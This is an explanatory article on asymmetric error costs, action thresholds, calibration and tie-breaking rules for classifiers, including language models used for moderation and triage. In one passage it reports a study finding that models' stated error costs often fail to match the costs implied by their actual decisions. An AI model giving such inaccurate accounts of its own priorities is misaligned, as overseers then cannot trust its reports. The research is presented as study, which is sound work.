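# Asymmetric error costs and how AI classifiers should break ties under ambiguity

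## What are asymmetric error costs, and what counts as a tie?

Error costs are asymmetric when a yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways and one does more harm than the other. For example, a bank annoys a customer if it refuses a genuine card payment, but loses the money if it approves a fraudulent one. Statisticians and decision theorists have long studied this problem, and computer scientists took it up as cost-sensitive learning. The field's central observation, stated by Elkan (2001) in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is that it can be right to act as if one thing is true even when the other is more probable. The bank may sensibly refuse a very large payment that is probably legitimate.

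Developers have recently begun to do this kind of sorting with language models, which are programs trained to predict text. They tell the models in words which kind of error to prefer.

### The two errors and their costs

A binary classifier assigns each case to one of two classes. Most classifiers first estimate the probability that some condition is present, then compare that estimate with a cut-off.

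Suppose a forum uses a system to look for threats in messages. The system can act, by flagging a message and holding it back, or it can let the message through. Flagging a harmless message is a false positive, because the system acted when the condition was absent. Letting a real threat through is a false negative, or a miss. Suppose the forum's owners set the cost of a false positive (c_FP) at 20, the cost of a false negative (c_FN) at 80, and the cost of a correct decision at 0.

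Elkan notes that a cost can be money, wasted time, or the severity of an illness, and that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision. Costs of 1 and 4 would therefore lead to the same decisions on the forum.

Very different kinds of work have this structure. In one test problem from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a model must decide whether to offer academic support to a struggling student. Unnecessary support has a cost of 100, and failing to step in before the student drops out has a cost of 1,000. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) covers the filters that developers put around language models, where letting a harmful message through is a critical failure and blocking a harmless one only makes the product less useful. Demir (2026) points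 out in *Commit or Abstain?* that in legal research, a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary "none of these" means one more lookup for the lawyer.

People do not always agree on how serious each error is. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) describes a miss in public comment moderation as real harm left to spread and a needless removal as censorship, and calls the right cut-off "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant".

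### Whether the probability deserves trust

A rule that weighs costs by probabilities needs reliable probabilities, and the usual standard for these is calibration. *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on a share p of the days given a probability p of rain. On the forum, about thirty of every hundred messages that the classifier puts at 30% should be threats. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that gives every message the forum's overall rate of threats is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one message from another.

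Researchers commonly measure miscalibration as expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping cases by score and averaging the gap between the scores and the actual outcomes. Messoudi and Mansar measured it for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The error was 0.034 (about 3 percentage points) on a set of content moderation prompts and 0.29 (about 29 points) on a set of scientific documents to filter by relevance. A buyer can therefore infer rather little about how well a model is calibrated on their own cases from a vendor's general assurance that it is calibrated.

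A classifier can abstain from deciding a case and leave it to a person, another system or a default action. Coverage is the share of cases it does decide. If the forum's system settles 900 messages out of 1,000 and passes the rest to a moderator, its coverage is 90%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) states that a more selective system can make fewer errors on the cases it answers but answers fewer of them. This gain depends on which cases the system abstains on, since abstaining at random lowers coverage without lowering the expected error rate on the remaining cases. For fully automated settings, where nobody can take over, Messoudi and Mansar have the system take the cautious action when in doubt, blocking the input or keeping the document.

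Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to train or tune a system and the cases it handles in use. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs that then has to recognise drawings of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Both are examples of covariate shift, a change in the inputs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, in which one class becomes more common while each class looks the same as before, and concept shift, in which the same input now deserves a different label. All three could occur on the forum within a year if new slang arrives, a feud triples the share of threats, and the owners widen their definition of a threat. Any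 of these shifts can make a classifier that was well calibrated at launch poorly calibrated.

### A language model as the classifier

Developers build a traditional safety classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labelling each one safe or unsafe under some policy, and training on the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier has no direct access to the policy. It has to infer the policy from patterns in the labelled examples, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

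With a language model, the policy goes into the prompt, the model's input text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) joins an instruction, the policy and the content to judge into one prompt. The model outputs a label, "violation" or "no violation", sometimes with its reasoning. OpenAI's safeguard models work this way, so a developer can revise the policy by editing the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models.

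A prompt that states a policy can also state a rule for doubtful cases. The forum's owners might write that a needless flag costs 20 and a miss costs 80, that the model should flag anything above a given probability, or "when in doubt, flag". To check whether a model follows a declared rule like these, we need the model's probability for the case. An ordinary language model outputs only a label, but there are three common ways to get a probability from it.

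The most direct way to get a score from a language model is to read its token probabilities. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate token a probability before selecting one. If the label is 1 for a threat and 0 for none, the probabilities of those two tokens can serve as the classifier's score. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models classify moral values, takes the label the model produced, looks for the opposite label among the twenty most likely tokens, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the opposite label isn't among the twenty, the produced label gets a probability of exactly 1, so some of the certainty in these scores comes from the twenty-token cutoff.

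One can also ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence is the number the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. It found that stated confidence was often a multiple of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were. The token probabilities also tended to be higher.

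Repeated sampling asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers, so three flags in ten tries give a probability of 30%. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the method appeals partly because it works on commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders cannot see. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Yamin and colleagues use a hybrid, asking the model to state a probability five times and averaging the results.

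A newer kind of product, the decision model, makes the extraction unnecessary. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the user supplies a text and a yes-or-no statement about it, and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jev gives no reasoning with the number, so if it marks a message as spam, the user can't tell which words made the difference.

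These readings can disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Even a single method can give different results for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

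A forum message might have a probability of 12% on one reading and 35% on another, so a rule to flag messages above 20% would flag it only on the second reading. Anyone who reports that a model followed or broke its rule therefore has to say which probability they used.

### Three things called ambiguity

"When in doubt" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the facts are uncertain. "I'll be outside your house tonight" could come from a stalker or from a friend who is picking you up. Everyone agrees that the message is a threat if it comes from the stalker but not if it comes from the friend, so more information about the sender would settle the question. A probability describes this kind of doubt well, and the costs of 20 and 80 apply to it directly.

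In other cases everyone knows the facts, but it is unclear which category they fall under. If one user quotes a violent song lyric at another, careful moderators may disagree about whether it counts as a "threat". Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language for teaching is a violation. They distinguish unclear wording from two other reasons why annotators (the people or models who label the data) disagree: some have misunderstood the task, and some hold different values. Misunderstandings call for better training and quality control, unclear wording for a clearer policy, and different values for deliberation about whose view should count. They acknowledge that unclear wording and different values are hard to separate, since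 clarifying a policy often means taking a side. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) estimates how unclear a rule is by how much different people would disagree when applying it to concrete cases.

Yadav warns against treating such disagreement as a probability of error. If half of the annotators call a comment toxic, the 50% measures a split over values, not the chance that removing the comment is objectively a mistake. A model's own score is also an unreliable guide to the split. Yadav ran an inexpensive decision model on 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic, and found almost no correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). Among comments that the model scored at 0.97, the average share of raters who saw toxicity was 0.49. An instruction to flag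 uncertain cases would miss many of these comments because the model's score indicates high confidence.

In other cases, the facts and the category are as clear as they will get, but nobody has stated the costs of the errors. For example, a model gives a message a 30% chance of belonging to the category, but the owners have never said how bad a miss is compared with a needless flag. More evidence about the message will not help. Yamin and colleagues build test items of this kind by withholding one of the costs, and they count declining to choose as the correct answer. Deployed models usually answer anyway. The balance their answers strike between false positives and false negatives, whether or not anyone chose it, is the model's default operating point.

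### Exact ties and mere uncertainty

Strictly, a tie occurs when both actions have the same expected cost, which is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. If wrongly flagging a message costs 20 and wrongly letting one through costs 80, the tie falls at a 20% probability that the message should be flagged. This probability is the action threshold, written p*. At p*, flagging has an expected cost of 16 (an 80% chance of losing 20), and so does letting the message through (a 20% chance of losing 80). Elkan observes that either decision is optimal at exact equality. The choice of tie-breaking rule therefore does not change the expected cost. Testers still need a convention, because a model that states its confidence in steps of 5% can easily give exactly 20%. Yamin and colleagues treat equality as a reason to act.

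"The model is unsure" usually means that its probability is somewhere near 50%, which is different from a tie between the expected costs of two actions. On the forum, flagging a message at 50% has an expected cost of 10 and letting it through has an expected cost of 40, so the most uncertain message is easy to decide. The close calls are near the tie point of 20%, at 18% or 22% for example, and most people would describe those messages as probably harmless. An instruction such as "when in doubt, flag" is therefore ambiguous. It could apply only to exact ties, in which case it changes almost nothing, or to everything between, say, 20% and 80%, in which case it decides a great many cases.

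Three questions follow. What should the rule be, given the two costs and a probability? When models are given a rule, do they decide each case as it requires, based on the probability they assign to that case? And do they still follow the rule when the inputs, the wording or the stakes change?

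## How sure must a classifier be before it acts?

A classifier minimizes its expected cost by acting whenever the probability of the condition reaches the action threshold, p*. When correct decisions cost nothing, this threshold depends only on the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

Let p be the probability that a forum message is a threat. Flagging the message is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is a threat, so that has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging costs no more than letting the message through when

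(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Collecting the terms in p and dividing gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = p*.

With the forum's costs of 20 and 80, p* is 20/100, or 0.2. A message with a 0.30 probability of being harmful is probably harmless, but the forum should still flag it. Flagging has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14, and letting it through has an expected cost of 0.30 × 80 = 24.

If both errors are equally bad, p* is 0.5 and the classifier picks the more probable class. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this threshold because they maximise accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, find it hard to imagine a task where the two errors are equally bad. They mention mushroom picking, where mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

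The threshold p* falls to 1/11, or about 9%, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, and rises to 10/11, or about 91%, if the reverse is true. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, points out that a criminal verdict has the same structure as a choice between treatments. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should therefore convict only when at least 91% sure.

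### When correct decisions also have costs

Elkan's general version gives each of the four possible outcomes its own cost. If c_TP is the cost of correctly acting and c_TN the cost of correctly holding back, the threshold becomes

p* = (c_FP − c_TN) / [(c_FP − c_TN) + (c_FN − c_TP)].

Each bracket is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one. Suppose a moderator has to read every flagged message, which costs the forum 4 per message. A needless flag now costs 24, a correct flag costs 4, and a miss still costs 80. The threshold rises from 20% to 24%, because 24/(24 + (80 − 4)) = 0.24.

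Elkan requires both brackets to be positive. If handling a real threat cost the forum more than missing one, flagging would be the worse choice for both threats and harmless messages, so no probability of a threat could justify it.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud reaches about 15% and a $1,000 payment when it reaches about 4%, so a single cut-off would be wrong for most payments.

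Elkan prefers to count benefits instead of costs, because it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. The German credit dataset, a collection of loan applications, came with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid. The 5 is money the bank loses, while the 1 is profit it fails to earn. Elkan argues that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal and the profit should be recorded as a benefit of lending. The mistake doesn't change the threshold in this case, since under either matrix the bank should refuse once the chance of default reaches one in six. But it does distort totals. Elkan describes two groups of customers whose effects on the bank's assets differ by 8, while their total costs in the matrix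 differ by 6.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the version that Pauker and Kassirer developed. Net benefit is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. Net harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

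harm / (harm + benefit).

These are the same quantities as Elkan's two bracketed terms. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, it is worth giving whenever the probability that the patient is sick is above 10%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails if the costs already include the probability. This can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, and then count the risk of that event twice. The forum's owners could make a similar mistake if they set a low cost for a miss because most alarming messages turn out to be harmless, and then multiplied that cost by the low probability that this message is a threat.

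### The same threshold on an ROC curve

Developers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to choose a cut-off. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate, which on the forum is the share of threats the system flags. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. As the cut-off falls, the point moves from the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything.

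Suppose 2% of the forum's messages are threats, so 10,000 messages contain 200 threats and 9,800 harmless messages. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 98 needless flags, which cost 1,960. Raising the true positive rate by one point catches two more threats, which saves 160. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile only while the curve rises by at least 12.25 points (1,960/160) for each point it moves to the right, so the best operating point is where the slope has fallen to 12.25.

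Provost and Fawcett give the general formula:

slope = (c_FP × share of negatives) / (c_FN × share of positives).

All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost, and the best point is where the curve touches the highest such line. In their example, negatives outnumber positives by five to one. The slope is 5 if the errors cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

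The slope depends on the base rate, the share of cases where the condition is present. If 10% of the forum's messages were threats, the slope would be 2.25 and the best point would be further up the curve. The action threshold would still be 20%, because a calibrated probability for each message already reflects the base rate. The two methods give the same threshold. The slope of the curve at a given score is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often threats get that score than harmless messages do. At a base rate of 2%, the odds of a threat are 2 to 98 before the system reads the message. Multiplying those odds by the slope of 12.25 gives 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%.

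A point chosen on an ROC curve is therefore right only for the base rate the developers assumed. If the curve is never as steep as the required slope, the best point is the bottom left corner. The forum should then flag nothing, because no message reaches a probability of 20%.

### What "when in doubt" asks for

Many real instructions specify neither costs nor a threshold. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it will take "the safer route" and give that person the under-18 version. This rule doesn't determine which version a user with a 10% chance of being a minor should get.

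The rule "when in doubt, choose the safer action" hardly ever applies to scores computed from token probabilities if it covers only exact ties, because these scores almost never equal a threshold such as 20% exactly. If the rule changes a noticeable number of decisions, it has moved the threshold by an unspecified amount.

This can lead to worse decisions by the owners' own standards. Suppose the forum gives a model its costs of 20 for a wrong flag and 80 for a miss, adds "when in doubt, flag", and the model starts flagging everything above 10%. For a message at 12%, flagging has an expected cost of 17.6, compared with 9.6 for letting it through. The costs already reflect how much worse a miss is, so the added phrase makes the model count that difference twice.

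In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. Some prompts stated only how many times worse one error was than the other. Others also told the model to "err towards" high or low when uncertain. With the added phrase, the models' operating points were more spread out on the ROC graph, but the points for different cost ratios did not separate clearly within each direction. We would expect this if the phrase moved the threshold by an amount that had little to do with the stated costs.

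When a model's confidence scores are round numbers, many messages can tie at once. Suppose a calibrated model puts 60 messages at exactly 20%, so that 12 are threats and 48 are harmless. Flagging all 60 costs 48 × 20 = 960, and letting them all through costs 12 × 80 = 960. The totals are equal, but flagging wrongly holds back 48 people's messages, while letting them through exposes 12 people to threats. According to Manski, the usual practice is to give one action priority. "When in doubt, flag" is a sensible way to do that, provided everyone understands that "doubt" means an exact tie.

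Tied scores also complicate testing. Provost and Fawcett note that an ROC curve can look too good or too bad depending on the order in which a program counts positive and negative cases with the same score. They solve this by counting all the tied cases before drawing the next point.

Owners can turn the phrase from a tie-breaker into a threshold by asking how many needless flags they would accept to prevent one miss. If the answer is k, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 20% for four needless flags, 10% for nine, and 5% for nineteen. Conversely, someone who says that a 5% chance of a threat is enough to justify a flag is treating a miss as nineteen times as bad as a needless flag.

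Defining doubt as a band, say from 20% to 80%, and taking the safer action within it amounts to setting a single threshold. The forum would flag messages above the band and let through those below it anyway. If flagging is the safer action, the threshold is therefore 20%. If letting messages through is safer, the threshold is 80%.

A band between two thresholds is useful only if the classifier acts differently inside it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer add a diagnostic test as a third option and derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A classifier that abstains on intermediate scores has the same structure.

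Error rates can't show whether a system followed its rule unless the threshold is stated. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's age estimation had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was also treating some adults as teenagers. Both errors can occur under a cautious rule. If a system's scores don't separate minors from adults well, even a low threshold for treating users as minors can miss many minors while misclassifying many adults.

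A quick appeal also makes a false positive less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. If appeals reduced the forum's cost of a needless flag from 20 to 5, p* would fall from 20% to about 6%. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version of ChatGPT can regain full access by confirming their age with a selfie. The reduction in harm may be smaller there, since TechRadar found users who regarded the age check as an invasion of privacy.

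### When only a range of probabilities is known

Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, argues that the evidence sometimes supports only a range for a patient's risk, not a single number. A classifier's users can face the same problem, for instance when two ways of measuring a language model's confidence give 12% and 35% for the same message.

A range of probabilities is often enough, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below p*. The forum should flag a message whose probability is somewhere between 25% and 60%, since that whole range is above p*. The decision is harder when the range includes p*.

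One solution is to choose the action with the lower worst-case expected cost. If the probability of harm lies between L and U, flagging has its highest expected cost, (1 − L) × c_FP, at L, where the message is most likely to be harmless. Letting the message through has its highest expected cost, U × c_FN, at U.

For a message with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, flagging costs at most 0.9 × 20 = 18 and letting it through costs at most 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the forum should flag it. For a range of 0.05 to 0.2, flagging costs at most 19 and letting it through at most 16, so the forum should let it through. That range only just reaches the threshold, but the rule can also favour letting a message through when part of its range lies above the threshold. For a range of 0.05 to 0.22, the worst-case costs are 19 for flagging and 17.6 for letting it through.

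Some algebra shows how the rule treats a range. It flags the message when

p* × L + (1 − p*) × U ≥ p*.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two ends of the range. With costs of 20 and 80, the forum treats each message as if its probability were four-fifths of the way up the range, and compares that probability with 20%. A higher cost for a miss therefore both lowers the threshold and raises the assumed probability.

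In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply a worst-case rule to question answering. "Credal" refers to a set of probability distributions used instead of a single one. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of the same language model. The adapters differ in their settings and training samples. Each gives a probability for an answer, and the lowest and highest form a range. The upper end also includes the probability of any answers the search did not generate, since those might have meant the same thing as the answer being scored.

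In their version, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −κ, and not answering is worth 0. If L is the lowest probability that an answer is correct, answering is worth at least L − κ(1 − L), so the model should answer when L ≥ κ/(1 + κ). The upper end of the range doesn't affect this decision, because not answering is always worth 0.

The table gives their results for three models on 250 questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. Each cell shows the share of questions answered, followed by the accuracy of those answers.

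| Cost of a wrong answer (κ) | Probability needed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 54%, 93% correct | 56%, 94% correct | 37%, 90% correct |
| 1 | 50% | 40%, 95% correct | 47%, 96% correct | 31%, 91% correct |
| 2 | 67% | 28%, 97% correct | 31%, 99% correct | 22%, 98% correct |
| 4 | 80% | 16%, 100% correct | 18%, 100% correct | 14%, 100% correct |

As the declared cost goes up, coverage falls and accuracy rises, as they should. The perfect scores in the last row rest on only 35 to 45 answers per model. In every cell, accuracy is well above the probability the rule required. Some of that gap is normal, because many answers have probabilities well above the threshold, but the gap also suggests that the lowest of five probabilities is a pessimistic estimate.

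### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Critics have long objected that worst-case rules give too much weight to remote possibilities. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a strong version of this objection for choices between a new treatment and the status quo, when the data can only narrow the treatment's effect to a range. In that case, the rule that maximises worst-case welfare keeps the status quo whatever the data show. The paper traces criticism of such rules to Savage in 1951.

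Manchingal and colleagues' own results include an example of this problem. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that came with a supporting passage, Llama's top-ranked answer was correct 86% of the time. With κ at 1, the worst-case rule let it answer only 1% of the questions, for a score of about 0.01 per question. Answering all of them would have scored 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. Even with κ at 4, answering everything would have scored 0.30, while the rule allowed no answers and scored 0. The ranges were wide mainly because the adapters gave, on average, 80% of their probability to answers that the search never wrote out. Most of the uncertainty came from this unfinished search and had little to do with whether the top answer was right.

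But the same caution helped when the evidence was bad. When the researchers replaced the passages in CoQA with wrong ones, the accuracy of Gemma's top-ranked answer fell from 78% to 12%, and the share of questions the system answered fell from 47.6% to 3.6%. (This version of the rule had no declared cost, but it agreed with the κ = 1 rule at least 98.4% of the time on the original questions.) With κ at 1, answering everything would have lost 0.76 per question, while the cautious system lost about 0.01. So a worst-case rule still responds to evidence, as long as the evidence changes the range.

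Manski prefers a less cautious way to handle a range, which is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the action that would have been best at the true probability. Suppose a forum message has a probability between 0 and 0.3. The worst-case rule flags it, because flagging costs at most 20 and letting it through costs at most 24. The regret from letting it through is largest if the true probability is 0.3, where it equals 10 because flagging would have cost 14. The regret from flagging is largest if the true probability is 0, where it equals 20. The regret rule therefore lets the message through.

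In a yes-or-no decision like the forum's, applying the regret rule means comparing the midpoint of the range with p*. The rule is easy to apply and counts the loss from a miss only once, in the threshold. It seems the better default for a forum with wide ranges and a steady stream of harmless messages. The worst-case rule makes more sense for owners who care about the total loss, including the part they could not have avoided.

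Manski shows that under the regret rule, choosing at random can do better than always taking the same action. For a message whose probability lies between 10% and 30%, the midpoint is exactly 20%, and either action has a maximum regret of 10. If the forum instead tosses a coin to decide whether to flag each such message, the maximum expected regret falls to 5. But a random decision would be hard to explain to someone whose message was flagged.

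Neither rule can make up for a bad range. Manchingal and colleagues point out that adding adapters can widen a range but never narrow it, so a system can become more cautious just because its developers trained more adapters. If all five adapters have learned the same mistake, the range will be narrow but wrong, and the system will give the wrong answer with high confidence.

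## Who decides which error is worse?

The threshold formula takes the error costs as given. A classifier can learn from data how often messages are threats, but not how bad it is to miss one. If nobody makes that judgement, users get the system's default threshold, which may not be what anyone would have chosen.

### Is choosing a threshold a value judgement?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid ethical choices. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of error in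 such decisions inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. The same finding may guide many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of proof could suit them all.

Jeffrey's division of labour is a good design for a classifier. If a model returns 12% and the forum's owners set the cut-off, they can change it later without retraining the model, and another forum with different priorities can use the same score. A model that outputs only "violation" or "no violation" doesn't allow this, because its answer already combines a probability with some weighing of the errors.

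But value judgements can affect the probability too. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a cancer rate, and classifying them wrongly as tumour-free would make a dangerous chemical look safe. The forum has the same problem with its training labels. If annotators label every borderline message a threat to be on the safe side, the model will learn to give such messages high probabilities, and the owners will then apply a cautious cut-off to scores that the labelling has already raised.

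In emergency medicine, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability of an emergency from the weighing of errors, much as Jeffrey proposed. Two doctors can agree on that probability and still disagree about whether to send the patient to hospital. A crowded city hospital may reasonably want a different trade-off from a remote clinic or an anxious parent at midnight, so the researchers conclude that no single weighting of the errors is correct.

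### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known cost ratio comes from English law. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, written in the 1760s, William Blackstone said that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treated as a ratio of costs, this gives the same threshold as Manski's juror, 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin raised the number of guilty people to a hundred, which gives a threshold of 100/101, or about 99%. If two jurors agree that a defendant is 95% likely to be guilty, the one who follows Blackstone should convict and the one who follows Franklin should acquit.

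Strictly, Blackstone gives only a minimum for how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. Someone who thinks it is fifty times as bad would also agree with his statement.

The ratio of errors depends on the cases that come to court as well as on the costs, so the cost ratio shouldn't be mistaken for a target number of errors. Suppose a court tries 100 defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty and 100 who are each 80% likely. With a threshold of 91%, it convicts the first group, including about 5 innocent people, and acquits the second, including about 80 guilty ones. That is about 16 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If the second group were each only 20% likely to be guilty, the same threshold would produce about 4 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

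### How to obtain the costs

The simplest way to decide which error is worse is to state a penalty for each. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how language models triage patients in Nigerian primary care, does this for three kinds of health system. The model must refer a patient immediately, refer them the same day or treat them on the spot. In one system, where hospitals have plenty of room, the penalty is 50 for a missed emergency and low for a needless referral. In another, where hospitals are nearly full, the penalty is 8 for a needless urgent referral and moderate for a missed emergency. Stating the numbers lets others dispute them, but people may find it hard to put a number on a harm, and the number they give may not match how they act.

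Many people find it easier to say which of two mistakes is worse than to give each one a number. With enough of these comparisons, a statistical model can place all the mistakes on one scale. This is especially useful when the severity of a mistake differs in every case.

People's past choices can also show how much worse they consider one error than the other. Suppose a moderator flags messages they consider 20% likely to be threats but lets through those at 15%. Their threshold lies between the two, so they are treating a missed threat as roughly four to six times as bad as a needless flag.

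Real choices are rarely so consistent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore use a method from economics that allows for some randomness. They gave four language models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, they asked a model for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They assumed that the probability of choosing an action a is

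exp(−expected cost of a) / (sum of the same term over all three actions),

so cheaper actions are more likely but not certain. They then searched for the costs that made the model's actual decisions most probable. Only the ratios between these costs mean anything, for example how much worse a miss is than a false positive.

The researchers also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, led to the decision the model made.

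| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage here because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions, but a match of 24% is still very poor. The models mostly overstated how much more weight they gave to misses than to false positives. Asking a model about its priorities is therefore a bad way to learn them.

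Inferred costs may not be stable, either. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring now had a higher cost. The method also depends on knowing what the decision-maker believed, because the same choice can reflect a high cost for a miss or an inflated estimate of the risk. And it only describes how someone has behaved. If a moderator let threats through out of tiredness, the method would infer costs that the forum's owners would probably reject.

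### UtilityBench: a cost for every question

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons to give each of 15,000 questions its own error cost. Half the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half lack necessary information or rest on false premises, so the right response is to refuse.

Language models did most of the judging. From each set of four questions, they picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. Two models judged each set, and up to three more judged it if the first two disagreed. The researchers then combined the judgements on 18,750 sets into a single scale.

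Comparisons show only relative costs, so the researchers had to choose a unit. They gave a correct answer a value of 1 and set the median cost of a wrong one at 2, citing psychological research which found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Individual costs range from 0.07 to about 105.

To check the models' judgements, 25 master's and doctoral students compared 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings also agreed on questions from the same dataset, so the models were doing more than ranking medicine above trivia. This is decent evidence for the order of the costs, but not for the choice of 2 as the median, and patients might rank the harms differently from graduate students.

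Refusing a question earns 1 if the question has no answer and loses 2 if it does. Suppose a model knows that a question is answerable, its answer has a probability p of being correct, and a wrong answer costs L. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth −2, so the model should answer when

p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L).

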